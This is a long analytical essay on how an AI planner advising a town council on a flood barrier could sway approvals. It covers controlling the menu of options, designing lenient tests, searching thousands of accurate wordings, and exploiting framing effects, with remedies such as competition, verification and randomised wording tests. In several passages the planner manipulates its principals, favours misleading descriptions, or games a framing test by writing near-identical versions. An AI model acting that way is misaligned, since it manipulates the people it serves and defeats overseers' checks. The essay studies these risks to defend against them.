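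Attempts to control spending may therefore backfire. In the 1970s the US Congress considered "zero-base" reviews, in which programmes would regularly have to justify their whole budgets. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, because legislators would accept a large budget to save a programme they needed. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where school districts needed voters' approval to spend above a legal limit that depended on their spending in 1916. Other things being equal, their model predicts higher spending in districts with a low limit, where a "no" vote would do more damage.

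Adding a $50 million option to the menu removes the planner's power in the flood case, because the council will choose it. If the best alternative instead costs $35 million or $65 million, the planner can get no more than $65 million, because the council won't accept a plan farther from its ideal than that alternative. Leaving one option off the menu could therefore cost the town $50 million, even if every statement about the remaining option is accurate.

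Extra votes don't help the planner when the only question is the size of the budget, because once the council has $50 million it will refuse any change. They can help when a plan has several parts and several people vote on it. Suppose three districts, each with a third of the votes, share a $90 million budget equally, and the planner favours a prestige project that none of them values. It holds three votes:

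| Proposal | North | South | West | Project | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | |
| First vote | 40 | 40 | 0 | 10 | North, South |
| Second vote | 50 | 0 | 10 | 30 | North, West |
| Third vote | 0 | 10 | 20 | 60 | South, West |

Every proposal wins two to one, and the project ends up with two-thirds of the money. No one could lead a single decider along this path, because each change would have to leave that person better off.

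Voters in these districts consider only the proposal in front of them. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* found that the setter's influence over voters who look ahead grows again under the wider range of agendas that legislatures actually use, although many theorists had thought such voters would be much safer. In the model in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), the setter can adapt each proposal to the result of the last vote. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (a situation where nobody gains by changing strategy alone), even though the voters look ahead and she cannot commit to future proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences that holds in problems like dividing a budget.

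### Selective information

A planner can also influence a vote on a single barrier by choosing what to find out about it. Suppose a barrier design is good with probability 0.3, and the council approves it if the council thinks that probability is at least 0.5. Imagine 100 such towns, 30 with a good design and 70 with a bad one. None approves without further information, but 30 approve if every town learns whether its design is good.

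The planner can get more approvals with a lenient test. It might simulate only storms from the south, which all the good barriers and three-sevenths of the bad ones survive. It reports each result truthfully, and the councils know how lenient the test is. All 30 good designs pass, along with 30 of the bad ones. A council whose design passes therefore puts the probability that it is good at exactly 0.5 and approves. The other 40 councils know that their designs are bad. As a result, 60% of councils approve, twice as many as under full information.

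*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate and a judge who chooses whether to convict. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She reasons correctly each time, yet she convicts 60% of defendants.

The planner cannot get such a decider to approve more designs than this. At least half of the designs that councils approve must be good, because a careful council would notice if approving them were a mistake. Only 30 designs are good, so councils can approve at most 60. In general, the highest possible approval rate is the starting probability divided by the threshold, up to 100%. A council that wanted to be 75% sure would approve at most 40% of designs.

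The beliefs of a decider who follows Bayes's rule (the formula for revising a probability given evidence) must average to the starting probability. Here 60% of councils assign a probability of 0.5 and 40% assign 0, which averages 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction on the beliefs a sender can produce.

The lenient test doesn't make the councils' decisions more accurate. Without a planner, they would reject every design and be right in 70 towns out of 100. With the test, they correctly reject 40 bad designs and correctly approve 30 good ones, which also makes 70. The test is informative, but the planner has chosen it so that it causes as many errors as it prevents.

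The model assumes that the planner cannot hide or change a result once it has one. That suits a drug trial whose design the company must register in advance, but a planner working alone could rerun a simulation until the barrier passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that giving up this commitment never helps the sender, so 60% remains the ceiling against a rational council. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes conditions under which a sender can still match the outcome with commitment by repeating a test and disclosing only the best result. For instance, a bad barrier with a 24% chance of passing one simulation has about a three-sevenths chance of passing at least one of two. The council will draw the right conclusion from a single reported pass if it knows the planner ran two simulations, but will be too confident if it thinks the planner ran only one.

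### The best of a thousand wordings

The same plan can have thousands of accurate descriptions, and a language model can write them in minutes. Suppose their approval rates are normally distributed around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so that about two-thirds of them win approval between 45% and 55% of the time. A planner that picks a description at random gets approval 50% of the time on average. If it instead picks the best of 10 random descriptions, the average rises to about 58%, and it reaches about 63% with the best of 100 and 66% with the best of 1,000.

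| Wordings compared | Best wording, if the planner knows every rate | Best-looking wording, if it tried each on 100 councils |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 55% |
| 100 | 63% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 74% | 67% |

Some planners would gain the first few points even if they chose their wording at random. Searching over wordings makes that gain reliable, and training that rewards approval gives a planner a reason to search.

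The middle column assumes that the planner knows how often each wording succeeds. The last column instead assumes that the planner tries each wording on 100 councils, where sampling error is about as large as the real differences between wordings. The wording that scores best has then partly been lucky, so its true success rate is lower than its score. Testing 1,000 wordings this way would take 100,000 councils, so a real planner would have to rely on its own predictions of how councils respond.

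It also assumes that the wordings are independent. A thousand paraphrases by one model may amount to 20 distinct alternatives with minor variations, and searching all thousand would then gain little more than searching those 20. The bell curve may also be wrong at the extremes. If 30 of 100 councils would refuse under any accurate description, no search limited to accurate descriptions can raise approval above 70%.

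The 5-point spread is a guess. Doubling it doubles the gain, so the best of 100 wordings would reach 75%. In the classic framing experiments, results for two descriptions of the same choice often differ by more than 20 points, which suggests that 5 is low for a choice between a sure thing and a gamble, though it may be high for an ordinary reworded message.

Finally, the descriptions may not all be equivalent. Some might imply that the barrier will never fail, or mislead a councillor about its cost. A search that rewards only approval will favour these, and the more descriptions it tries, the more likely it is to select a misleading one that the planner's accuracy check missed.

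### What a perfect reasoner can resist

A council whose choices don't depend on how options are described (description invariance) is fully protected against a planner that searches for the wording most likely to win, because every wording would win at the same rate. It is still vulnerable to agenda control and selective information, because these change the options or evidence it sees, and it responds correctly to those real differences.

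| | Agenda control | Selective information | Search over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on a perfect reasoner? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the planner must know | The council's ideal and what follows a rejection | The council's starting belief and its threshold | How councils respond to each wording |
| What limits the planner | The best alternative on the menu | Starting probability divided by threshold | The share of councils that wording can sway |
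| Result in the flood example | $100 million instead of $50 million | 60% approval instead of 30% | 66% approval instead of 50% |

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (2023) studies a proposer who combines these methods, controlling both the proposal and the information. If the decider is certain to want to move in the proposer's direction, the proposer does best by revealing nothing. Suppose the council's ideal budget is $30 million or $70 million, with equal probability, depending on how fast the sea rises. Assume now that its losses grow with the square of the gap between the budget and its ideal. A council that doesn't know the rate of rise then acts as if its ideal were $50 million, and accepts $100 million. If the planner revealed the rate, the council would accept $60 million in one case and $120 million (all the planner wants) in the other, an average of $90 million. So a planner that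 favoured spending would do worse, on average, by investigating the sea level.

The advice changes if the council might want to move the other way. Suppose its ideal is either $70 million or a $20 million cut to existing spending. If it doesn't know which, it acts as if its ideal were $25 million and accepts $50 million. If it does know, it approves either nothing or $120 million, an average of $60 million, so the planner gains by telling the truth.

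### What changes as the planner predicts people better

A planner has less power over the agenda when it doesn't know what the decider wants. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) shows that a proposer in this position often does better by offering a menu than by making a single proposal. The best menu includes everything between the status quo and the proposer's favourite if higher ideals are no more likely than lower ones, or if the proposer is sufficiently averse to risk.

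Suppose the planner thinks the council's ideal budget is equally likely to be anywhere from zero to $120 million, and it wants the budget to be as close to $120 million as possible on average. If it offers every budget in that range, the council picks its ideal and the average is $60 million. If it offers only $120 million, councils with an ideal of at least $60 million accept and the rest refuse, leaving the budget at zero, so the average is again $60 million. Kartik and colleagues' result implies that no other procedure does better. A planner that disliked risk would offer the full range, because offering only $120 million gives an even chance of getting all of it or nothing.

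If the planner can predict each council's ideal budget exactly, it proposes $120 million to every council with an ideal of at least $60 million, and double the ideal to the others. The average budget rises to $90 million, and councils in the lower half end up no better off than if they had built nothing, whereas the open menu would have given them exactly what they wanted. A council that states its ideal budget in its instructions gives the planner the same advantage, so doing this is safe only if the planner shares its goals.

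Better prediction does not raise the limit on what a planner can achieve through selective information, but it makes that limit easier to reach. The 60% rule is fragile because it leaves the council exactly at its threshold. If the true starting probability were 0.2 instead of 0.3, a pass on the same test would raise it only to 0.37, and every council would refuse. A planner unsure of the threshold would need a stricter test. One where a pass raises the council's belief to 0.6 would cut approvals to 50%.

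Past decisions can leave the starting probability very uncertain. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that a court convicts 40% of defendants. If the court convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence, the share of guilty defendants could be anywhere from 20% to nearly 70%. A planner that knew only how often councils approve barriers would be equally uncertain, but it would be less so if it could model each council's beliefs.

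A planner needs to understand barriers as well as people. Suppose it can identify 25 of the 100 designs as bad but cannot distinguish among the other 75, of which 30 are good. Each of those 75 has only a 0.4 chance of being good, so no report can persuade a careful council to approve one. As the planner's engineering improves, it becomes able to get 60 approvals, but also to tell each council the truth, which would be far more useful to them.

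The ceiling holds only if the council knows how lenient the test is, and it may not when the planner is much more capable than the council. Suppose the councils think that only one bad design in seven can pass the simulation, when in fact they all can. A pass then seems to raise the probability that the design is good to 0.75, and all 100 councils approve. This can happen even if the simulation is accurate in every detail that the councils can follow. Their protection depended on being able to work out how much a favourable report should count, and they may lose that ability without noticing.

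A similar gap would strengthen agenda control. Kartik and colleagues point out that a decider who knows what she wants may still depend on the proposer to find the options. If nobody in town could design a sound $50 million defence, the council could ask the planner for one but couldn't check a reply that none exists. A more capable planner could also search many designs for the one it favours most among those the council would only just accept.

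Searching through more descriptions has diminishing returns on its own, and going from 1,000 to a million adds only 8 points. Predicting how individual councils will respond matters more. Suppose that of 100 councils, 50 approve under either of two descriptions, 10 approve only under the first, 10 only under the second, and 30 under neither. Each description wins 60%, so the presentation effect is zero, and an experiment comparing the two would seem to show that wording makes no difference. But a planner that could match the description to the council would win 70%. With many descriptions, the limit is the share of councils that would approve under at least one of them.

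### Competition, repeated dealing and verification

Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's position would lead to the outcome voters want or preserve some of the setter's power. In the flood case, the answer depends on the rival planners' goals. If each wants its own design chosen, they will undercut each other until one offers $50 million. But if both want high spending, whoever designs the project, both can propose $100 million, and the council gains nothing by asking a second planner.

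Competition between planners can also change what the council learns. Suppose a second planner favours relocation and wants the council to reject the barrier. It gains by running a stricter simulation on any design that the first planner has passed. The method in Kamenica (2019), *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, implies that the council ends up fully informed, and approval falls from 60% to 30%. If both planners favour the barrier, approval can stay at 60%.

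Kamenica's review gives a more general result. When every sender can add any information it likes, competing senders never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded. They may reveal different information, however, and a particular decider can be better off when they collude. If senders move in turn, adding one to the middle or end of the sequence can reduce what the decider learns.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies this idea to AI advisers whose goals all differ from the user's. Competition can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned adviser if some weighted mix of the advisers' goals matches the user's. A council that cares equally about safety and cost could do well with one planner that cares only about safety and another only about cost. If both planners overvalued construction, no mix would match the council's goals. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic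 Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users, and finds that advisers competing for each user separately must reveal everything to win that user.

These results are theorems about idealised markets. They require advisers with different biases, but planners built on the same model may well share theirs, as Gao and Xiao's analysts shared methodological habits. The deciders must also work out their best response to several advisers at once, which *Emergent Alignment via Competition* notes can be computationally intractable in the worst case. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) considers a case that a small council is more likely to face, a single misaligned adviser with no competitor.

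Repeated dealing discourages lying, since a planner that passes every bad barrier will eventually get a reputation for it. But the lenient test involves no lies, and its record would be exactly as promised, with half the approved barriers turning out to be good. Reputation can even make it easier for the planner to use selective information. Kamenica cites work showing that a sender who deals with a series of deciders can sometimes rely on its reputation instead of a formal commitment to make its reports more credible.

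A council that expects to use the planner again can do better by committing to an approval rule. If it announces that it will approve only barriers that are at least 75% likely to be good, and keeps to this, the planner must use a stricter test. Then 40 towns approve, and only 10 of their barriers are bad. Keeping to the rule is difficult because a council would be tempted to make an exception for a barrier with a 60% chance of being good. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) develops a related idea for several imperfectly informed advisers. The decider can make honest reporting an equilibrium by committing in advance to a rule for acting on their reports, which may be partly random.

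Being able to verify a planner's claims can help a council even if it never does so. Suppose an independent survey would reveal whether a barrier is good, and costs a tenth of what the right decision is worth. A council that thought a barrier had a 50% chance of being good would commission the survey and reject a bad design. To avoid the survey, the planner must make the council at least 90% sure that the barrier is good, so approvals drop from 60 towns in 100 to about 33, of which 30 are good. Councils now decide correctly in about 97 towns instead of 70, without commissioning any surveys. However, Kamenica reports that in some models the threat of a decider's own research leaves the decider worse off.

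The same survey would not protect a council from agenda control, because the $100 million barrier may be as good as the planner says. The useful check is an independent estimate of what $50 million would buy. Checking facts does not help against a search over wordings, because every wording considered is accurate. The chosen page also would not show whether the planner had tried one description or a thousand, so an auditor would need the planner's records of the search.

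## What does an approval show if another description would have reversed it?

A planner asks for approval partly to find out what the decider wants. Suppose the council approves the barrier after reading that it protects 9,000 households, and would have rejected it after reading that it leaves 1,000 exposed. The barrier and the council's values are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the wording. If the planner infers from the approval that the town mainly wants to protect as many homes as possible, and designs its next plan around that goal, it is treating an effect of its own wording as evidence of what the town wants.

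Description invariance is therefore a useful test of whether an approval is evidence of the decider's preference, whatever it implies about rationality. An approval may reflect the decider's values if it would have been the same under another description. If rewording would have reversed it, the approval can't show which option the decider prefers, and at most shows that any preference was too weak to hold when the wording changed. But a planner normally sees one answer to one description, so it can't determine from that answer what the other description would have produced.

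### Recovering preferences from inconsistent choices

Some of the missing information can be recovered when many people face the same choice. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) gives a method for this. It can be applied to the disease problem, where 72% chose the sure programme when it was described in terms of lives saved and 22% chose it when it was described in deaths.

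Suppose no student would have chosen the sure programme when reading about deaths but rejected it when reading about lives saved. Then the 22% who chose it when they read about deaths would have chosen it under either description, and the 28% who rejected it when they read about lives saved would have rejected it under either. The other 50% would have changed their choice with the wording. Among the consistent half, 44% (22 out of 50) preferred the sure programme, a slight lean towards the gamble that is hard to guess from either the 72% or the 22% alone.

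The method also shows that some answers are better evidence than others. Of every 100 students, 72 chose the sure programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22 of those 72 (31%) would have chosen it under either description. The preferences of the other 50 are unknown, so approval of a favourably described option is weak evidence that the person prefers it. All 28 who refused the sure programme did so even though the wording favoured it, so their refusals reveal a preference. Similarly, a planner that describes its barrier attractively learns more from a rejection than from an approval.

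Information theory offers another way to measure the wording's influence. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a choice goes one way with probability p, the uncertainty about it in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half the students read each description, 47% choose the sure programme overall, and the uncertainty about a student's choice is H(0.47) = 0.997 bits. Once we know which description the student read, it falls to H(0.72) = 0.855 or H(0.22) = 0.760, an average of 0.808. Knowing the wording therefore removes about 0.19 bits of uncertainty. It would remove a full bit if everyone who read one description chose the sure programme and everyone who read the other rejected it. Someone guessing each student's choice would be right 53% of the time without knowing the wording and 75% of the time knowing it.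 The remaining 0.81 bits don't all reflect the students' values, since moods and misreadings also affect choices.

### What the method assumes

Goldin and Reck's calculation needs four assumptions. First, the frame must not affect what people actually prefer. In their example, someone who picks ice cream in summer and hot chocolate in winter is not showing a framing effect, because the season changes what the person wants. Second, the people who see each frame must be alike, which random assignment ensures. Third, anyone who would choose the same option under both frames must really prefer it. Fourth, the frame must move everyone it affects in the same direction.

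The fourth assumption can fail. Some readers may distrust cheerful descriptions and choose the sure programme only when they read about deaths. If 10% of the students were like this, 12% would always choose the sure programme, 18% would never choose it, and 60% would follow the wording. Then 12 out of every 30 consistent students, or 40%, would prefer the sure programme. Goldin and Reck prove that ignoring people who react against the wording always pulls the estimate towards 50%, so the conclusion that consistent students leaned towards the gamble still holds.

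The preferences of everyone, including those who followed the wording, are much harder to pin down:

| Assumption | Consistent students who prefer the sure programme | All students who prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves against the frame | 44% | 22% to 72% |
| Some people may move against it | 44% or less | 0% to 94% |

Without the fourth assumption, switches in opposite directions can cancel out and hide what most deciders prefer. If 20 of 100 councils always approve the barrier, 40 approve it only under one description and 40 only under the other, then 60 approve it under each description. Yet the 80 that switch could all be better off without the barrier. Goldin and Reck point out that a majority can choose one option under every frame even though a majority prefers the other.

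The 44% figure applies to everyone only if people who follow the wording have the same preferences as people who don't. This was not true of the company pension plans that Goldin and Reck studied, where some employees had to opt in and others had to opt out. Employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol, so the consistent employees' choices understated how many employees wanted to enrol. One remedy is to compare people with similar characteristics, such as age or education. Another is to change how carefully people choose without changing what they want. For example, a planner could give some councils an extra week to decide. If that made more of them consistent, the planner could learn the preferences of councils that would otherwise have followed the wording.

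According to Goldin and Reck, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) proposed drawing conclusions about preferences only from choices in which a person is consistent. This is cautious, but it leaves out people whose choices depend on the frame, and it is hard to apply when each person has chosen only once. Salant and Rubinstein (2008) supplied the idea of a frame as a feature that affects choice without bearing on preference. In later work, they proposed modelling how preferences and frames together produce behaviour, then using the model to infer preferences from behaviour. This method can cover everyone, but the answer depends on the model. If "200 people will be saved" reveals what people really want, 72% prefer the sure programme, but if "400 people will die" does, only 22% do, and the choices alone can't show which is right.

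*Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (2025) is closer to the second approach. It assumes that framing an option can raise its perceived value, then works out which patterns of choice would contradict that assumption.

Goldin and Reck's reasoning also implies that choosing the wording at random pulls the result towards an even split, even though it is meant to favour neither side. Suppose a referendum on the barrier needs a two-thirds majority, and of every 100 voters, 56 always vote yes, 24 always vote no and 20 follow the question's wording. Among the 80 consistent voters, 70% are in favour. If a coin toss decides each voter's wording, about 10 of the other 20 vote yes, and the barrier narrowly fails with about 66% of the vote.

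### What a choice of words gives away

The case for the invariance test assumed that two accurate descriptions with the same figures give the decider the same information. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) challenges this assumption. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is, but they are information equivalent only if the decider can't learn anything relevant from which one the speaker chose.

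Speakers don't choose descriptions at random. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe a research team's record to a manager, and those who had read that the team was impressive were more likely to count its successes than those who had read that it was poor. In another experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one until each was half full. When asked for the "half-empty" cup, they tended to hand over the one that had started full. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the cup used to hold more water.

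Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, use Bayes's rule to show that if a speaker is more likely to use a description when some fact is true than when it is false, hearing the description makes that fact more likely. Suppose a planner writes "protects 9,000 households" 80% of the time when the barrier is better than most schemes of its size and 40% of the time when it is worse, and otherwise writes "leaves 1,000 exposed". A council that starts with even odds should treat the wording as evidence and put the probability that the barrier is better at 67% after reading "protects" and at 25% after reading "leaves 1,000 exposed".

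Attribute framing seems to work largely by changing what people assume is typical. In an experiment described in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025), people valued a basketball player more if he "made 40% of shots" than if he "missed 60%". A second group read one of these descriptions and estimated how often a typical player scores, and those who read "made" gave lower estimates. A third group read both figures along with one of those estimates. Their valuations showed a similar gap, even though they all read the same description of the player. In a further experiment, the wording barely affected people who knew a lot about basketball, presumably because they already knew how often a typical player scores, but the framing of a medical question affected them as much as anyone else. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this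 account with the traditional one, in which "lean" on a packet of beef simply has more pleasant associations than "fat".

A council that approves the barrier because the planner used the word "protects" may be reasonably inferring that the planner favors it. But the approval then partly repeats the planner's opinion, so the planner can't treat it as independent evidence that the barrier suits the town. Similarly, a patient's agreement with a diagnosis shouldn't reassure a doctor if the patient learned the diagnosis from the doctor's tone of voice.

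The council is also right to rely on the planner's wording only if that wording depends on the facts. Leong (2018) compared the usual cooperative setting with one in which speaker and listener competed. In the competitive setting, speakers stopped choosing frames according to the reference point (such as how full the cup had been), and listeners stopped drawing conclusions from them. A planner trained to win approval might write "protects" about every barrier, good or bad, and the council could then learn nothing about a barrier from that word. The people in Leong's experiment apparently adapted to competition, but a council may not know whether its planner is cooperative.

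Leakage doesn't clearly explain the disease problem. McKenzie and colleagues point out that both programmes get the same frame. An explanation based on leakage would therefore have to show why a speaker who talks about lives saved is hinting that the sure programme is better, and nobody has established this.

### "At least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel (2014) raised a different objection. He thinks people naturally read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 will die". On that reading, the sure programme is better in the first version than in the second, and choosing it only in the first would be reasonable. The two descriptions wouldn't report the same outcome, so the students wouldn't have violated description invariance.

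Mandel tested this by adding the word "exactly" to the numbers. With the original wording, 58% of participants chose the sure option when they read about lives saved, and 26% when they read about deaths. With "exactly 200" saved and "exactly 400" deaths, 59% and 43% chose it. The gap was half as large, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.293).

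Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even when the options said "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In his two latest classes, with 250 students in total, 63% chose the sure option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die. McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles with money, where people show similar reversals. That reading therefore probably explains little of the disease problem. A planner can still take the simple precaution of saying whether a number is exact, a minimum or an estimate before comparing two ways of reporting it.

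### When switching is reasonable

Description invariance also assumes that a rational person has a complete ranking, in which any two options are either exactly equal or one is better. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this is an unreasonable demand. Suppose the council thinks protecting one more household is worth between $20,000 and $30,000. It should clearly pay an extra $1 million to protect 100 more households and clearly refuse to pay $4 million. At $2.5 million, its values don't settle the matter. Cutting the price by $100,000 still wouldn't settle it, so the council isn't exactly indifferent either. If one description leads the council to pay the $2.5 million and another leads it to refuse, neither decision is a mistake.

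Values can also conflict. McKenzie and colleagues cite Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between leaving France to fight the Nazis and staying to support his mother. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that in such cases it can be rational for preferences to depend on the frame. For example, a council might prefer the barrier over relocation when it thinks of the barrier as protecting most of the town, and prefer relocation when it thinks of the barrier as abandoning the poorest district, even though it knows the barrier is the same. He thinks rational people need to be able to look at a hard problem from several perspectives and compare what each brings out.

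Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, reply that Bermúdez confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes. On their view, the council faces an ordinary trade-off because it likes one aspect of the barrier and dislikes another, but still has to decide about the barrier as a whole. The reply doesn't show that every council can make that trade-off. Bermúdez's argument is also limited, since he doesn't use it to explain simple risky-choice effects like the disease problem.

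Both arguments may well succeed in defending the decider, but they don't restore the approval as evidence of a preference. If the council's values leave the choice open, its approval of the barrier shows only that the barrier is acceptable. The planner may be justified in going ahead, but it would be wrong to conclude that the town values protecting many households above protecting a few badly exposed ones. That conclusion would then shape every later plan, although the council never reached it.

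### Approvals that pass the test and show nothing

Failing the invariance test shows that an approval depended on how the plan was described, but passing it shows much less. Councillors who approve every plan, or who always defer to the planner's recommendation, give the same answer under any description. Their choices pass the test without showing anything about their values.

These people also distort the recovery method's results, because it counts them as consistent. Of the 100 councils in the earlier example, 80 were consistent, and 50 of those seemed to prefer the barrier. If 20 of those 50 would have approved anything the planner sent them, then 30 of the 60 consistent councils that judged for themselves preferred the barrier, which is half rather than a majority.

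People can also make the same mistake under every frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, people choose between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and either may be the default. Someone who is too impatient for their own good takes the early payment whichever option is the default. Because their choice is consistent, the method wrongly records the early payment as what they prefer. Likewise, if the whole council has misunderstood the barrier's maintenance costs, it may approve the barrier under either description and regret it.

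A useful test must therefore change more than the wording. It should also change the plan itself and, separately, the planner's recommendation:

| Kind of decider | Same plan, new wording | Much worse plan, same recommendation | Same plan, planner recommends another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges by own values | Same answer | Rejects | Same answer, unless the reasons are new |
| Follows the wording | Switches | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording |
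| Approves everything | Approves | Approves | Approves |
| Always defers | Approves | Approves | Switches |

The last column uses the method of the Anthropic trial, in which a coin flip decided which option each agent favoured. Real people will rarely match a single row exactly. A sensible decider gives some weight to expert advice, so a switch in the last column is suspicious only if the planner offered no argument that the decider could have found convincing.

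### Testing an AI planner

A company that runs a planner for many users could build such a test into it. For a sample of plans, someone writes a second description with the same facts, and a reviewer checks that a reader could work out each description from the other. The software shows each user one of the two at random and records which. The difference in approval rates between the two descriptions measures the effect of presentation, and Goldin and Reck's method gives the share of users whose decisions didn't depend on the wording. A smaller sample can include worse plans or a different recommendation, as long as users know in advance that this may happen and nobody carries out a test plan.

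The planner should not write both descriptions itself. If its developers reward it for passing the test, it could write two versions that barely differ, and the framing effect would look small. Even a fair test covers only the descriptions in it. Users who answer the same way to "protects 9,000" and "leaves 1,000 exposed" might still change their answer if the description gave the cost per household.

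Users should also know that the wording is chosen at random. Otherwise they may reasonably read "protects" as a hint about the planner's opinion, which the wording no longer reveals. Random assignment also removes any useful hint, but the planner can replace it with a plain statement in both versions, such as that the barrier protects more households than most schemes of its size.

The larger problem is the number of people needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in approval from 70% to 50%, the usual standard, a test needs about 90 people per description. For a drop from 60% to 55%, it needs about 1,500. A coding tool with hundreds of thousands of users can manage that, though their plans will differ, so the result is an average over many kinds of plan. A town with 24 councillors and one harbour can't, because with 12 councillors per description, chance alone would typically produce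 a gap of about 20 points. The random assignment of descriptions will also decide some outcomes, which is serious for a flood barrier but minor for a spreadsheet.

The alternative is to ask the same person twice, once under each description. This shows directly who switches, so it doesn't require assuming that nobody moves against the frame, and it can work for a single council. But people remember their first answer and may repeat it to seem consistent, or they may work out what the test is for. McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions of a slightly modified disease problem. Under the first frame, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% under the second, and about 20% of people showed a framing effect. The 16-point gap is much smaller than the original 50 points, perhaps partly because people saw both versions, although the participants and materials also differed. This implies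 that only about 2% to 4% of people moved against the frame, depending on whether the 20% includes them, which gives some support to Goldin and Reck's fourth assumption, at least for this problem.

Asking the same person twice also lets researchers ask whether they stand by a switch, which comparing separate groups doesn't. Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who contradicted themselves were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, but gave no figures. McKenzie and colleagues report that in Frisch (1993), between 47% and 69% of those who switched on the disease problem thought the two versions deserved the same answer. In McKenzie and colleagues' own experiment, people who had switched rated doing so as fairly reasonable (1.3 on a scale from −3 to 3), and reading arguments for and against description invariance hardly changed their minds. The experiment's results cover only the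 53% of participants who passed a difficult comprehension check. Kahneman and Tversky leave the decider to judge whether two descriptions differ in a way that matters, so by their standard, people who stand by their switch have not violated invariance.

A planner working for a town council could ask each councillor privately before the meeting whether they approve of the barrier, telling half of them that it "protects 9,000" and the others that it "leaves 1,000 exposed". Some days later, among other business, it could ask again using the other description. The first answers allow a rough comparison between the groups, since no councillor has an earlier answer to remember, and the second answers identify the councillors who switched. The planner can then show those councillors both descriptions together and ask what made the difference. One might reply that the exposed households are the poorest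 in town, which would tell the planner something about the goal that an approval of the barrier would not.

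## How many options should a planner present, and how often should it ask?

A planner that shows the council only one flood defence leaves councillors to imagine the alternatives, but if it shows forty, they may be unable to compare them. Similarly, a planner that never asks questions makes decisions that the council wanted to make, but if it asks about every step, councillors may stop reading what they approve. The evidence of harm is more consistent for too many questions than for too many options.

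### Choice overload

An experiment with jam made famous the idea that long lists stop people from choosing. Iyengar and Lepper (2000) set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams, and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off. The larger display attracted more shoppers, but only 3% of those who stopped bought a jam, compared with 30% at the smaller one. In another experiment, people chose from 6 or 30 chocolates. Those with 30 enjoyed choosing more but found it harder, and were less satisfied with the chocolate they picked (5.5 against 6.3 on a seven-point scale).

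Later experiments often failed to find this "choice overload". *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) pooled 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The small sets averaged 7 options and the large ones 34. The mean effect was d = 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so set size made almost no difference on average. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in an upscale German supermarket and found no overload. Published studies reported more overload than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias.

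An average effect of zero can hide real effects in opposite directions, and the results of these studies varied more than chance would explain. *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) found a significant overall effect after accounting for the conditions of each study. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the task was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they were trying to choose with little effort.

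Two small experiments in the data that Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled show how much complexity can matter. People chose from 6 or 30 pencils, and the larger set caused no overload when the researchers described each pencil by one feature. With six features, the overload effect was large (d = 0.81). For MP3 players, there was no overload at four features and a clear effect at nine. People with expertise or firm preferences, however, did better with more options.

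A council choosing a flood defence is a likely candidate for overload because the options are unfamiliar, each has many features, and the councillors must defend their vote in public. In *What Moderates the Too-Much-Choice Effect?*, Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd had 598 people choose among restaurants, charities or music, and overload was mostly absent. According to Jarrett's *Is less always more?* (2009), only having to justify the choice made it more likely. The evidence on unfamiliar options is mixed. The glossary entry *Choice overload* cites work by Hadar and Sood (2014) suggesting that sellers should offer more choice where people feel ignorant, as with wine, and less where they feel knowledgeable, as with soft drinks.

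If complexity is the main problem, the planner could keep all twelve defences and describe each by three features, instead of cutting the list to three. The council should pick those features itself, as with any choice of measures.

### One plan, a short menu or a long list

A planner can ask for a yes or no to one plan, offer a few options, or list everything it found. These formats differ in how much work the council must do, how much power the planner has, and how much the planner learns from the answer.

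| | One plan, yes or no | Three to five options | Forty options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Judge one plan against doing nothing | Compare a few plans on the same features | Too much to compare in full |
| Planner's power | Limited only by how bad a rejection would be | Limited by the best alternative on the menu | Small over what appears, larger through order and grouping |
| What the choice shows | Whether the plan beats doing nothing | Which of several plans the council prefers | Perhaps only which acceptable plan it read first |

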